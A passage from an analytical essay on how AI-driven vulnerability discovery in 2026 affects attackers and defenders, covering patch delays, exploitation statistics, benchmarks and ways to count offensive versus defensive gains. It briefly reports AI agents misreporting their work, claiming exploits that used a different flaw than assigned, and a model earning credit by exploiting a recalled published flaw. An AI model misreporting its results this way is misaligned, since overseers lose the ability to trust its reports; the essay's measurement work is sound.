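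A patch for an ordinary flaw shows attackers what was wrong, but a switch to post-quantum algorithms doesn't, because organizations were already switching for fear of quantum computers. Defenders can therefore apply this remedy first and learn the details of the weakness later. In July, when Mythos Preview found weaknesses in a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and in a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES, Anthropic published its methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that no system in use was affected, so nobody needed time to prepare.

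Secrecy may not last, though. Other laboratories now know that there is something to find, and the joint statement acknowledges that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. If similar models tend to make similar discoveries, the time available to switch depends on how far behind the next capable model is. And if the weakness allows decryption, switching can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded.

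The switch to post-quantum cryptography will be quick for some systems and very slow for others. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Large suppliers can extend this protection to many customers at once. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, promised to help organizations and governments switch.

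Hardware is especially hard to update. Many devices accept new firmware only if it carries their manufacturer's digital signature, and in some the signature check is built into a chip. If attackers learned to forge that signature, they could install their own firmware, and the manufacturer might be unable to change the check. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a warning about such protections in guidance for the most sensitive US government systems. It said they may be hard to update during a device's life, and that buying the wrong equipment now could lead to "costly hardware replacement", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency also told system owners to list the cryptography they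 depend on and plan to replace hardware where necessary.

Government deadlines are years later than those of the two AI companies. An executive order issued earlier in 2026 moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants its highest-priority services to switch by 2031 and everyone else by 2035. The NCSC considers that soon enough, but an old controller that can't run the new algorithms will stay exposed until its owner replaces it.

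The replacements are also open to some doubt. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack poses no practical threat. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials now stress the ease of changing a system's algorithms as much as the strength of those algorithms. Owners of equipment that can switch algorithms only once could face the same problem again.

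### Ways to shorten the gap or live with it

Automatic updates are the most obvious answer, and they work well for phones and browsers. Makers can also release fixes sooner. If fixes are ready at random times and go out with the next release, moving from monthly to weekly releases cuts the average wait from about 15 days to three or four, which is still much longer than Mythos Preview's first hour. Microsoft can install some Windows patches without a restart, which removes one common reason for delay. Cloud software providers update everyone at once, so customers have nothing to install.

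Updating faster also carries risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. Companies release updates in stages so that such a mistake reaches only a few machines. When attackers took weeks to develop an exploit, waiting a few days to update added little risk. Now that they can do it faster, a delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm from bad updates than it allows from attacks. That balance may differ between an office laptop and a machine that keeps a patient alive.

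Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting solution would be to reduce the number of flaws that need urgent fixes, by rewriting critical code in memory-safe languages such as Rust or adding protections that defeat a whole type of exploit. This would also mean less work for the people who install fixes. But a machine benefits only once it receives the new software, and a device that no longer gets updates won't benefit until its owner replaces it.

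In the meantime, owners can isolate those devices. If a hospital scanner can communicate only with the one server that stores its images, an attacker has to take over that server first. Isolation would probably have limited WannaCry, which spread from machine to machine across networks. It doesn't require a patch or help from the manufacturer, but somebody has to know the device exists, which was the step that failed at Equifax. Isolation also becomes less effective if models get better at moving through networks.

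Governments can also require manufacturers to support what they sell. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of connected products to supply security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product, normally at least five years. As adopted, most of its requirements start in December 2027. British law already requires makers of connected consumer products to state how long they will provide updates. Such rules should improve future routers and cameras, but they do little for products whose support has already ended or whose manufacturer has gone bankrupt.

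Rules for manufacturers also don't cover organizations that fail to install the patches they get. Murphy and Stone want the law to set a minimum standard for security and let people sue a company that loses their data after neglecting reasonable precautions. Companies would then pay for harm that now falls mostly on their customers. Murphy and Stone expect this to work best on large companies, which have lawyers to warn them about the risk. Because a small business may never hear of the rule, Murphy and Stone also want governments to provide or subsidize security audits.

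## What recorded attacks show so far

Overloaded maintainers and slow updates do harm only if attackers use the flaws that remain. Governments and security firms now have records of attacks for most of 2026, and the main views imply different things about what those records should contain:

| View | Zero-day attacks | N-day attacks | Time from disclosure to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better discovery favors defenders | Fall in software that defenders search thoroughly | Stay low where updates are fast | Shortens, but matters little for machines that update quickly |
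| It favors attackers | Rise | Rise | Shortens |
| Defenders win after a costly transition | Rise or hold steady, then fall | Rise until most machines get the fixes | Shortens |
| It changes little | Hold steady | Hold steady | Stays about the same |

People who expect attackers to gain and people who expect a damaging transition predict nearly the same things for 2026, so this year's attacks can't show which group is right. Chauvin makes a more specific forecast, attributing the transition mainly to exploit-writing and slow updates. Many more n-day attacks with few additional zero-days would fit that forecast best.

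### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing gave only some firms access to Mythos Preview, which created something close to an experiment. Mosk compared 13 firms with access (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with two other groups: 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude, and 26 large firms from elsewhere, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Some of the 26 may have gained access when the program expanded in June, so Mosk follows them only to the end of May. The data are public records of 176,384 CVEs from January 2024 to October 2026, plus entries from China's national database.

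Looking only at the 13 firms before and after April would also pick up everything else that changed in 2026. Mosk therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same months. If disclosures triple in one group and grow by half in the other, the method credits access only with the remaining doubling. In simplified form, the equation is

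log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + month's general level + β × access

where N is the number of flaws a firm discloses in a month, and access is 1 for a firm that has the model and 0 for one that doesn't. The first two terms allow for the fact that Microsoft always discloses more than Huawei and that some months are busy for everyone. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access disclosed 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if they had grown at the Chinese firms' rate. For a firm that used to disclose 29 a month, that means about 36 more.

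When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should. But the size of the effect depends on the comparison. Relative to the 26 large firms, the increase is only about 40%, with weaker statistical support, though that comparison covers just the first two months and the effect grew later. The Chinese firms also couldn't use Anthropic's public models. When Mosk separated out the period since Opus 4.6 was released in February, the increase due to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. The doubling therefore seems to reflect access to Anthropic's models in general, with Mythos Preview accounting for a large part of it.

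High-impact flaws increased about two and a half times, so the additional flaws were not trivial. They also don't appear to be a backlog of old reports released all at once, because the median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Published flaws found by the firms' own security teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32.

Firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk measured this using flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which rewards outside researchers, had reported to software makers. The results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But they cover only fixed and published flaws, and by May Glasswing's members had found thousands they had not yet disclosed. Mosk accepts that a shortage of people to fix flaws may be holding those back.

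Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, and found that they moved to other firms' software. A researcher who had worked only on the 13 firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. These researchers were no more likely to stop working. The changes are small in absolute terms, since even those who had worked mostly on the 13 firms' code found only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may also have begun in 2025. If the shift is real, software that Mythos Preview had not searched got more human attention.

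### A smaller share of a larger number

Mosk then used the catalogs kept by CISA and VulnCheck to check which flaws attackers had exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days, meaning here flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the firm published them. The share exploited within three months, which was 1.9% before the launch, also fell by about two thirds relative to the 26 large firms.

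This looks like proof that the head start prevented attacks, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The first two rows of this table use rounded figures from Mosk's data, and the last two are hypothetical:

| | Flaws disclosed per month | Exploited within three months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 340 | 6.5 | 1.9% |
| April and May 2026 | 670 | 6.5 | 1.0% |
| If fixes had prevented half of the attacks | 670 | 3.25 | 0.5% |
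| If attackers had used the extra flaws at the old rate | 670 | 12.8 | 1.9% |

The share halves between the first two rows although attackers exploit exactly as many flaws as before. This is dilution: the firms added hundreds of flaws that nobody was attacking. (Mosk's estimate is a fall of two thirds because it also adjusts for the kinds of flaws and for changes at the other firms.)

When a firm starts scanning for flaws, the share of its known flaws that attackers have exploited will almost certainly fall, even if the scanning stops no attacks. Many zero-days become public only because somebody noticed an attack, so all of those have been exploited. Flaws found by reading code are usually not being used by any attacker, so adding them to the total lowers the exploited share.

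The constant number of exploited flaws is partly good news for defenders. If attackers had exploited the additional flaws at the old rate, the 13 firms would have had about six more exploited flaws every month. Rescorla had worried that publishing flaws causes attacks that might never have happened otherwise, but there is no sign of that here within the first three months.

The number of zero-days would have to fall to show that early access prevented attacks, but the Glasswing firms have only about four a month. Over the two months in which Mosk could compare them with other large firms, halving that number would have meant four fewer zero-days, which could easily happen by chance. Before the launch, attackers had also already developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026, so any benefit should take time to appear.

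Mosk concludes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. The standard errors in the study imply these 95% ranges for the change relative to the other large firms:

| Flaws in the 13 firms' products | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| All exploited within three months | −68% | +38% |
| Zero-days | −73% | +84% |
| N-days exploited within three months | −78% | +191% |

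The results do not rule out even a doubling for n-days alone, where the effects of slow updates and faster exploit-writing should appear first. The uncertainty may be larger than these results suggest because the treated group has only 13 firms, and Mosk calls even the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

The study's results also come from an unusually favorable situation, in which only defenders had the better model, Mythos Preview. Mosk could see when a firm released a fix but not when anyone installed it, so the study can't show how many machines became safer.

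### How many flaws attackers used in 2026

Firms without early access disclosed many more flaws too. By November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, the security association FIRST expected about 66,000 for the whole year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

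Mosk reports that Epoch AI (2026), which tracks 21 large software organizations, also found a spike in their high- and critical-severity CVEs after Glasswing's launch. Epoch AI warns that organizations report flaws very differently. Linux, for instance, began issuing its own CVEs in 2024 and assigned them to thousands of bug fixes.

Some of the increase in the totals comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding records for old flaws, but that can't explain the figures from individual products. One Chrome update in July 2026 fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google had found 401 of the 433 itself. VulnCheck attributes most of the year's increase to AI, though it credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the total.

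At first, recorded exploitation grew more slowly than the number of new CVEs. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck recorded the first known exploitation of 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs grew by 45%. Newly exploited flaws were equal to 1.4% of new CVEs, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The percentage fell while the number of exploited flaws rose, which is another case of dilution.

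Garrity also identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that these flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others, but with only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The 1.4% in the comparison also measures something different, because it counts attacks on flaws from earlier years and divides them by the number of new CVEs.

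A fairer comparison would follow new AI-found flaws and other new flaws for the same length of time. About 200 of the roughly 35,000 CVEs from the first half of 2026, or 0.6%, came under attack within 31 days. That is less than half the rate for AI-found flaws, but many of the AI-found flaws had probably been public for more than a month. So Garrity's data don't show whether attackers prefer AI-found flaws.

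The number of exploited flaws then seems to have risen faster. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalog in 2026 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), compared with 884 in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, additions rose from about 83 a month in the first half of 2026 to about 190 a month after that.

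CISA's smaller catalog followed a similar course. In late July, Business Standard reported no rise in it compared with 2025. By November 27, CISA had added 324 flaws, 45% more than the 224 that KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted for 2025. (That figure probably covers the same months, since the full-year total was about 240.)

These increases make it hard to argue that little has changed, but their timing alone can't show whether better models, wider monitoring or a few large campaigns explain them. Attacks were already increasing before Mythos Preview. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that the number of newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Garrity wrote during the summer that the effect of AI discovery had been "real but modest", a judgment worth revisiting given the later figures.

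### Google's count of zero-days and n-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30, provides the clearest evidence on which kind of attack is growing. It covers flaws disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 of those disclosed in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Those 141 are only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's percentage is six times as high, partly because its catalog is broader and partly because it includes attacks on older flaws.

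ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives monthly averages for all exploited flaws and for zero-days. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough figure for n-days, if both cover the same set of flaws:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 |

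N-days nearly tripled and accounted for more than half of the increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the group as saying that the growth did not come from "a flood of new zero-days". The group thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and published descriptions of flaws, because this is easier than finding new ones. That is close to what Chauvin predicted, but the group's figures don't show which attackers used AI.

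At 11 a month, zero-days would total about 132 in a year, though ITPro describes the increase as marginal. Google's highest yearly count so far is 100, in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026). Holley expects zero-days to fall in well-defended software, but Google's counts have not yet begun to fall. Those counts cover all software, including many products less well defended than Firefox.

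Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggested two explanations for the small increase in zero-days. One is that models aren't good enough yet to find important new flaws. The other, which he thinks is less likely, is that skilled attackers are finding many and using them unnoticed. Mythos Preview's discoveries make the first explanation hard to accept, at least for the best models. A third possibility is that attackers don't need new flaws while so many machines lack fixes for old ones.

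In the first eight months of 2026, attackers exploited 75 flaws that Google rates high-risk, compared with 28 in all of 2025. Defenders' own searches supply some of the flaws that attackers want. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this difference arises mainly because researchers point AI at sensitive software, so it reflects where people search more than what models can find.

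An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw, CVE-2026-1731, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of its disclosure, Google saw a group of attackers exploiting it, and within a week five more groups were doing so. They stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Hacktron's discovery protected customers who updated in the first few days but exposed the rest, and nobody knows how soon attackers would have found the flaw without it.

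Google's researchers point out that the monthly numbers are small enough for one busy campaign to change them noticeably. They also say public data miss many AI-found flaws, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. Comparisons between AI-found flaws and others therefore include only the AI-found flaws that somebody chose to credit to AI.

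### How soon attacks followed disclosure

In laboratory tests, models turned fixes into exploits within hours, but the records of real attacks are less consistent. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Clubic reports that it has shortened further since the summer. By contrast, the security company Recorded Future, quoted in Business Standard, says the average fell from 72 hours to 24.

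These figures must cover different sets of attacks. VulnCheck's median covers every flaw it newly recorded as exploited, including some that had been public for years. Recorded Future's average probably covers only flaws that attackers began exploiting quickly. An administrator can't use either figure to estimate how long a typical flaw can safely go unpatched, because attackers never exploit the great majority of flaws.

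VulnCheck's other figures suggest that the fastest attacks have not become more common:

| | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to first known attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |
| Share of newly exploited flaws under attack by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| New flaws under attack within 31 days | 196 (2024), 194 (2025) | About 200 |

If about as many flaws as before came under attack in the first month, the drop in the median must come from attacks after that month. Attackers may now be reaching some flaws after three months instead of a year. But the median would also fall, without attackers getting any faster, if VulnCheck recorded fewer first attacks on very old flaws.

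The share of flaws under attack by the day of publication is an imperfect measure of zero-days. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some makers announce a flaw before it gets a CVE, so attackers may have learned about it from the announcement. Still, applying the percentages to VulnCheck's totals gives about 116 flaws under attack by publication day in the first half of 2026, down slightly from an average of 128 per half-year in 2025, whereas Google's count of zero-days rose. Both sets of numbers are small, and the two organizations watch different software, so it isn't clear which better reflects attacks in general.

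Some attacks begin within hours of a flaw's publication. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a controller that runs refrigeration in supermarkets. VulnCheck saw the first attempt to exploit one an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US government's database. Attackers now use two of the 14, one of which gives them full control of the device without a password. The manufacturer stopped issuing fixes for the controller in March, so owners learned of the flaws but had no patch to install.

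French authorities had found controllers from this family among the equipment compromised in a sabotage campaign against refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the campaign. VulnCheck says the attacks it saw came from unconnected opportunists. These devices would have been dangerous even without a fast exploit, because their owners could only disconnect or replace them.

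### Why the record may mislead

Catalogs record when somebody noticed an attack, which may be long after it began, and the delay varies greatly between products. Mosk looked at flaws from before April 2026 that attackers are known to have used, and found that the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was zero days for the Glasswing firms' products and 175 days for the Chinese firms' products. Attackers use the flaws in the Chinese products mostly to take over routers and cameras, where few people look for intruders.

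One or two late discoveries could change the Chinese rate in Mosk's main comparison a lot. In the period around the launch, the catalogs show only eight Chinese flaws exploited within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. The 26 large firms are a better comparison here, because defenders detect attacks on their products about as quickly as attacks on the Glasswing firms' products. All recent totals will probably grow as more evidence of attacks comes in.

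The catalogs also have gaps. On vulnerable machines it runs as bait, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws it newly listed as exploited. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. A catalog can grow because more people are watching for attacks. A third of VulnCheck's new entries for the first half of 2026 concerned website software such as WordPress, and a company that monitors WordPress was the first to report 70 of them.

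Published exploits are an even less reliable guide to attacks. Relative to the other large firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds after the launch, about as much as disclosures did. But much of the supposed exploit code on GitHub doesn't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's reviewers now often find fake AI-written exploits for well-known flaws, and that their most common reason for rejecting a GitHub project is that it contains no exploit code. Mosk's data include GitHub projects of this kind, so the increase may overstate how many more flaws attackers can easily use.

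A steady number of exploited flaws is also hard to interpret if attackers have limited time and staff. Suppose they can exploit 20 flaws a month. They will exploit 20 whether the supply of usable flaws is 300, grows to 600, or is cut to 100 by defenders. The one-machine model counts all the flaws attackers could use, but the catalogs record only those they did use, so a steady count would not show whether defenders are removing flaws faster than attackers gain them.

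Mosk found some evidence that attackers do have such a limit. A standard scoring system that predicts which flaws attackers will exploit rated the additional Glasswing flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones, yet attackers did not use more of them. The scores rely partly on a flaw's type and on whether exploit code exists, so the additional flaws may only have looked dangerous. But if attackers were limited by labor, AI could supply that labor and raise the number of attacks, as Murphy and Stone expect. The faster growth in VulnCheck's and CISA's catalogs since the summer may be a sign of this.

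Harm depends on how many victims attackers reach with each flaw, but the catalogs count a flaw once whether criminals use it against one bank or 10,000 websites. If AI mainly lets attackers use the same flaws against more targets, as Schneier, Adkins and Evron expect, the rate of new entries could stay flat while the damage grows.

Most of the detailed data also come from months when attackers had much weaker models than the best-equipped defenders. Mosk's comparison with other large firms ends in May, and Google's figures end in August. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers considered about as capable as Mythos Preview, came out in September. Mosk can extend the study using the same design. Data from 2027 would cover zero-days that attackers developed after Glasswing began and attacks by people with a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

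## How to count discovery gains when comparing offense with defense

Attack records arrive late and omit many attacks, so tracking whether defense is keeping up with offensive AI also requires test scores and counts of flaws, which are available around the time of a model's release. But one result can count for either side. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also announced that the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes to Mozilla. The rating, which looks like a gain for attackers, and the 81 flaws, which look like a gain for defenders, both depend on the same skill at finding flaws.

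### What the Critical rating measures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working zero-day exploits of every severity level for them. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

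Both conditions require an attack. A model that found every flaw in Firefox but couldn't exploit any of them would meet neither, and the ability to patch the flaws it finds doesn't count toward the rating. The rating is meant to show how much harm a model could do, and therefore how strong its safeguards must be. It doesn't measure how much the model helps defenders.

The card describes the tests for Astra, the model that OpenAI trained further to make GPT-6 Cyber. Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's experts could stop it for safety reasons and check its results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas. The browser took 29 hours, plus another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official release, which had protections that the first copy lacked. The operating system took at most 12 hours. Afterward, OpenAI asked Astra to write reports and patches for the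 flaws it had found. The patches helped defenders but did not affect the rating.

A rating with so few levels is also a poor way to track progress. GPT-5.6 Cyber was rated High and GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, but a much better successor could still be rated Critical. Individual tests show progress in more detail. For example, OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets modeled on software in the company's own systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, broke into one, and Astra broke into ten.

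### What the tests record

In CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark, a model gets a program's code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model reproduces known flaws, not how well it finds new ones. Defenders need that skill to check reports, and attackers need it to start building an n-day exploit. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) noted in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Claude's success rate on CyberGym had doubled in four months. CyberMaterial reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6% by June, a score that leaves little room to tell newer models apart.

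BountyBench, also from 2025, comes closer to comparing the two sides. It tests whether models can detect, exploit and patch the same flaws, all of which companies have paid rewards for. It values each success at the reward, so the results for attack and defense are both in dollars. But a reward is what one company chose to pay for a report, and it may be far less than the damage an attack would do. A patch that passes the test protects only the machines on which it is installed. The 2025 results also come from models much weaker than those of late 2026.

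Most newer tests cover a single step:

| Test | What the model has to do | Recent score | Whom the skill helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw from its description | GPT-5.5-Cyber, 85.6% | Both |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines | GPT-5.5-Cyber, 69.8% | Both |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | GPT-6 Astra, 99.2% | Mostly attackers |
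| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into an exploit | GPT-6 Cyber, 48.5% | Mostly attackers |
| Sandbox Bench | Find a flaw and exploit it | GPT-6 Astra, 10 of 22 | Mostly attackers |
| Java flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge | Patch a known flaw | Claude Code, 16 of 19 | Defenders |

The last column is a judgment about who needs each skill most. For example, the skill SRE-Bench tests helps attackers more because software makers already have their own source code, though people who analyze malicious programs also need to work without source code.

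A variant of ExploitGym places a tempting service next to the target and tests whether the model leaves it alone. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of tests. This result matters to a defender who wants to run the model on a live network but hardly matters to an attacker.

Scores are comparable only between models that took a test under the same rules, and the rules can differ even when the test has the same name. GPT-5.5 exploited 13% of the flaws in ExploitGym when the benchmark's creators gave it two hours. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, the same model scored 25.95%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%. In November, OpenAI reported only 32.1% for the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber. The lower score is probably due to changes in the test. OpenAI now uses a version with 869 flaws instead of 898,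 keeps the model offline throughout, and counts an exploit only if it uses the assigned flaw.

Some successes also come from recalling published flaws. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a flaw from 2023, which it failed to exploit. The model then recalled a different published flaw, from 2024, and used that to take control. It got full credit, although an attacker would learn little from this about how the model handles unpublished flaws.

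### Four ways to count a discovery

A comparison of offense and defense still needs a way to count the scores that help both sides. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026 is a useful case for comparing ways to do this, because the company released figures for several steps. The search cost about $1.2 million and produced exploits for 948 flaws. CNA reports that 588 of these were previously unknown, so the other 360 were already known.

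Counting all discovery as offense makes it impossible to record a gain for defenders. The 81 Firefox flaws would count against them even after every user had installed the fixes, and defense would seem to fall further behind with each new model. This cautious approach does make sense when a company is deciding how to guard a model, because an attacker's model might find any flaw that a defender's model can. The Critical rating serves that purpose.

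Counting discovery as defense whenever defenders get the model first can overstate defensive gains, because defenders can have access long before anyone is safer. OpenAI, like Anthropic, favors giving trusted defenders a head start. But when OpenAI finished its work on the Linux flaws, ten days after starting, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 (6%) and prepared patches for another 43, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). People were discussing 299 of the flaws in public. Counting by access would have credited defenders with all 948.

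It can also be hard to tell who had access first, since OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber but had already released Astra to the public. Early access doesn't help defenders much where fixes are slow to install. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested an OpenAI model on a mock power plant, where it found two zero-days in software that manages data from protective relays. Although defenders found these flaws, power companies often can't update such software quickly.

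Another option is for the tracker to split the gain by stage, recording discovery as shared, working exploits as offense, and released and installed fixes as defense. This follows the work each side has to do and avoids mistaking a large number of reports for a large number of fixes. It needs much more data, though, and some steps don't clearly belong to one side. For example, OpenAI wrote its Linux exploits partly to decide which of more than 1,700 reproduced flaws maintainers should see first. Agents can also misreport what they did. In an early run, they claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different zero-day from the assigned one.

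Reported fixes need the same scrutiny as exploits. CyberMaterial reports that by June, people had marked about 70,000 findings from OpenAI's Codex Security tool as fixed. That is a better sign of defensive work than a count of findings. But the tool scans code as developers write it, so many of those flaws may never have reached a released product, and attackers may never have found some of the others.

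Finally, the tracker can leave discovery out and count only attacks. This avoids guessing whether a skill helps attackers or defenders, and people ultimately care about the harm from attacks. But the count comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model, and it doesn't explain why attacks rose or fell. It also misses exploited flaws that the catalogs leave out.

Converting everything to money, as BountyBench does, doesn't solve the problem. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that OpenAI compared its 948 exploits with prizes of $20,000 and $70,000 at hacking contests, which would value them at $18.9 million to $66.3 million. Such contests pay mainly for unknown flaws, and counting only the 588 new ones gives $11.8 million to $41.2 million. Even that range is too high, because the prizes were large because such exploits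 were rare. A price also can't show which side gains, since an attacker might pay as much for the exploit as a defender would for the report.

### A thousand flaws after a month and a year

Suppose the maker of a widely used product runs a new model on it and finds 1,000 flaws that nobody knew about. All the shares below are invented:

| | After one month | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a released fix | 30% | 90% |
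| Machines that have installed a given fix | 50% | 90% |
| Flaws attackers have found on their own | 2% | 40% |
| Released fixes that attackers have turned into exploits | 20% | 60% |

Attackers get a similar model, so they find many more flaws by the end of the year. Assume that these chances are independent and that attackers can exploit any flaw they themselves find. They use one in 20 of their exploits, and somebody notices half of the flaws they use.

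After a month, 700 flaws have no fix and attackers have found 2% of those, which gives them 14 zero-days. They also have exploits for 60 of the 300 fixed flaws. After a year they have 40 zero-days and exploits for 540 of the 900 fixed flaws. The four ways of counting record very different things:

| How the tracker counts | After one month | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| All discovery is offense | Offense gains 1,000 | Offense gains 1,000 |
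| Discovery is defense if defenders had the model first | Defense gains 1,000 | Defense gains 1,000 |
| Split by stage | Offense: 74 exploits. Defense: 300 fixes, on half of machines | Offense: 580 exploits. Defense: 900 fixes, on 90% of machines |
| Outcomes only | About 2 flaws seen in attacks | About 15 flaws seen in attacks |

The first two rows never change, whatever anybody does with the flaws. To see who actually gained, the tracker also has to ask what would have happened without the search. Assume that in that case nobody would have fixed anything, and attackers would have had only the flaws they found themselves. This table shows how many flaws attackers can use on one machine:

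| | Maker never searched | Machine updates at once | Average machine | Machine never updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one month | 20 | 14 | 44 | 74 |
| After one year | 400 | 40 | 94 | 580 |

As in the earlier model of one machine, the result depends on how fast the machine updates. The search leaves the average machine worse off after a month but much better off after a year.

In the later result, the search leaves the average machine with fewer than a quarter as many usable flaws, but counting only attacks makes it look harmful. Observers would have seen attackers use about 15 of the flaws in the first year with the search, compared with about 10 without it. Most of the 15 are already fixed on 90% of machines, yet each counts as much as a zero-day that works everywhere. Counting victims instead of flaws would avoid this mistake.

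The benefit again depends on what share of the flaws attackers would have found on their own. With these figures, the search helps the average machine after a year only if attackers would have found more than 6% of them. Someone tracking these gains can't tell which side gained from even an exact count of the flaws a model found without an estimate of how many attackers would have found.

A better flaw-finding score should therefore go in a separate row for skills that both sides share. Splitting by stage is the best of the four methods because it keeps the figures needed to estimate the effect on actual machines, though it doesn't produce a single score. GPT-6 Cyber's result on ExploitGym belongs mainly with offense. The 81 Firefox flaws belong with defense once users have the fixes, many of which Mozilla has already released.

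### Measures that could tell the sides apart

Four measures could show more directly whether better discovery is helping defenders, though each can also mislead.

#### Zero-day attacks per product scanned

If thorough scanning leaves attackers with fewer unknown flaws, zero-day attacks should fall in products that defenders have scanned with a new model, compared with similar unscanned products. But attackers may switch to unscanned products, so the tracker has to report attacks on both groups. If attacks on ten scanned products fall from ten to five and attacks on unscanned products rise by five, the scanned products look safer but the total hasn't changed.

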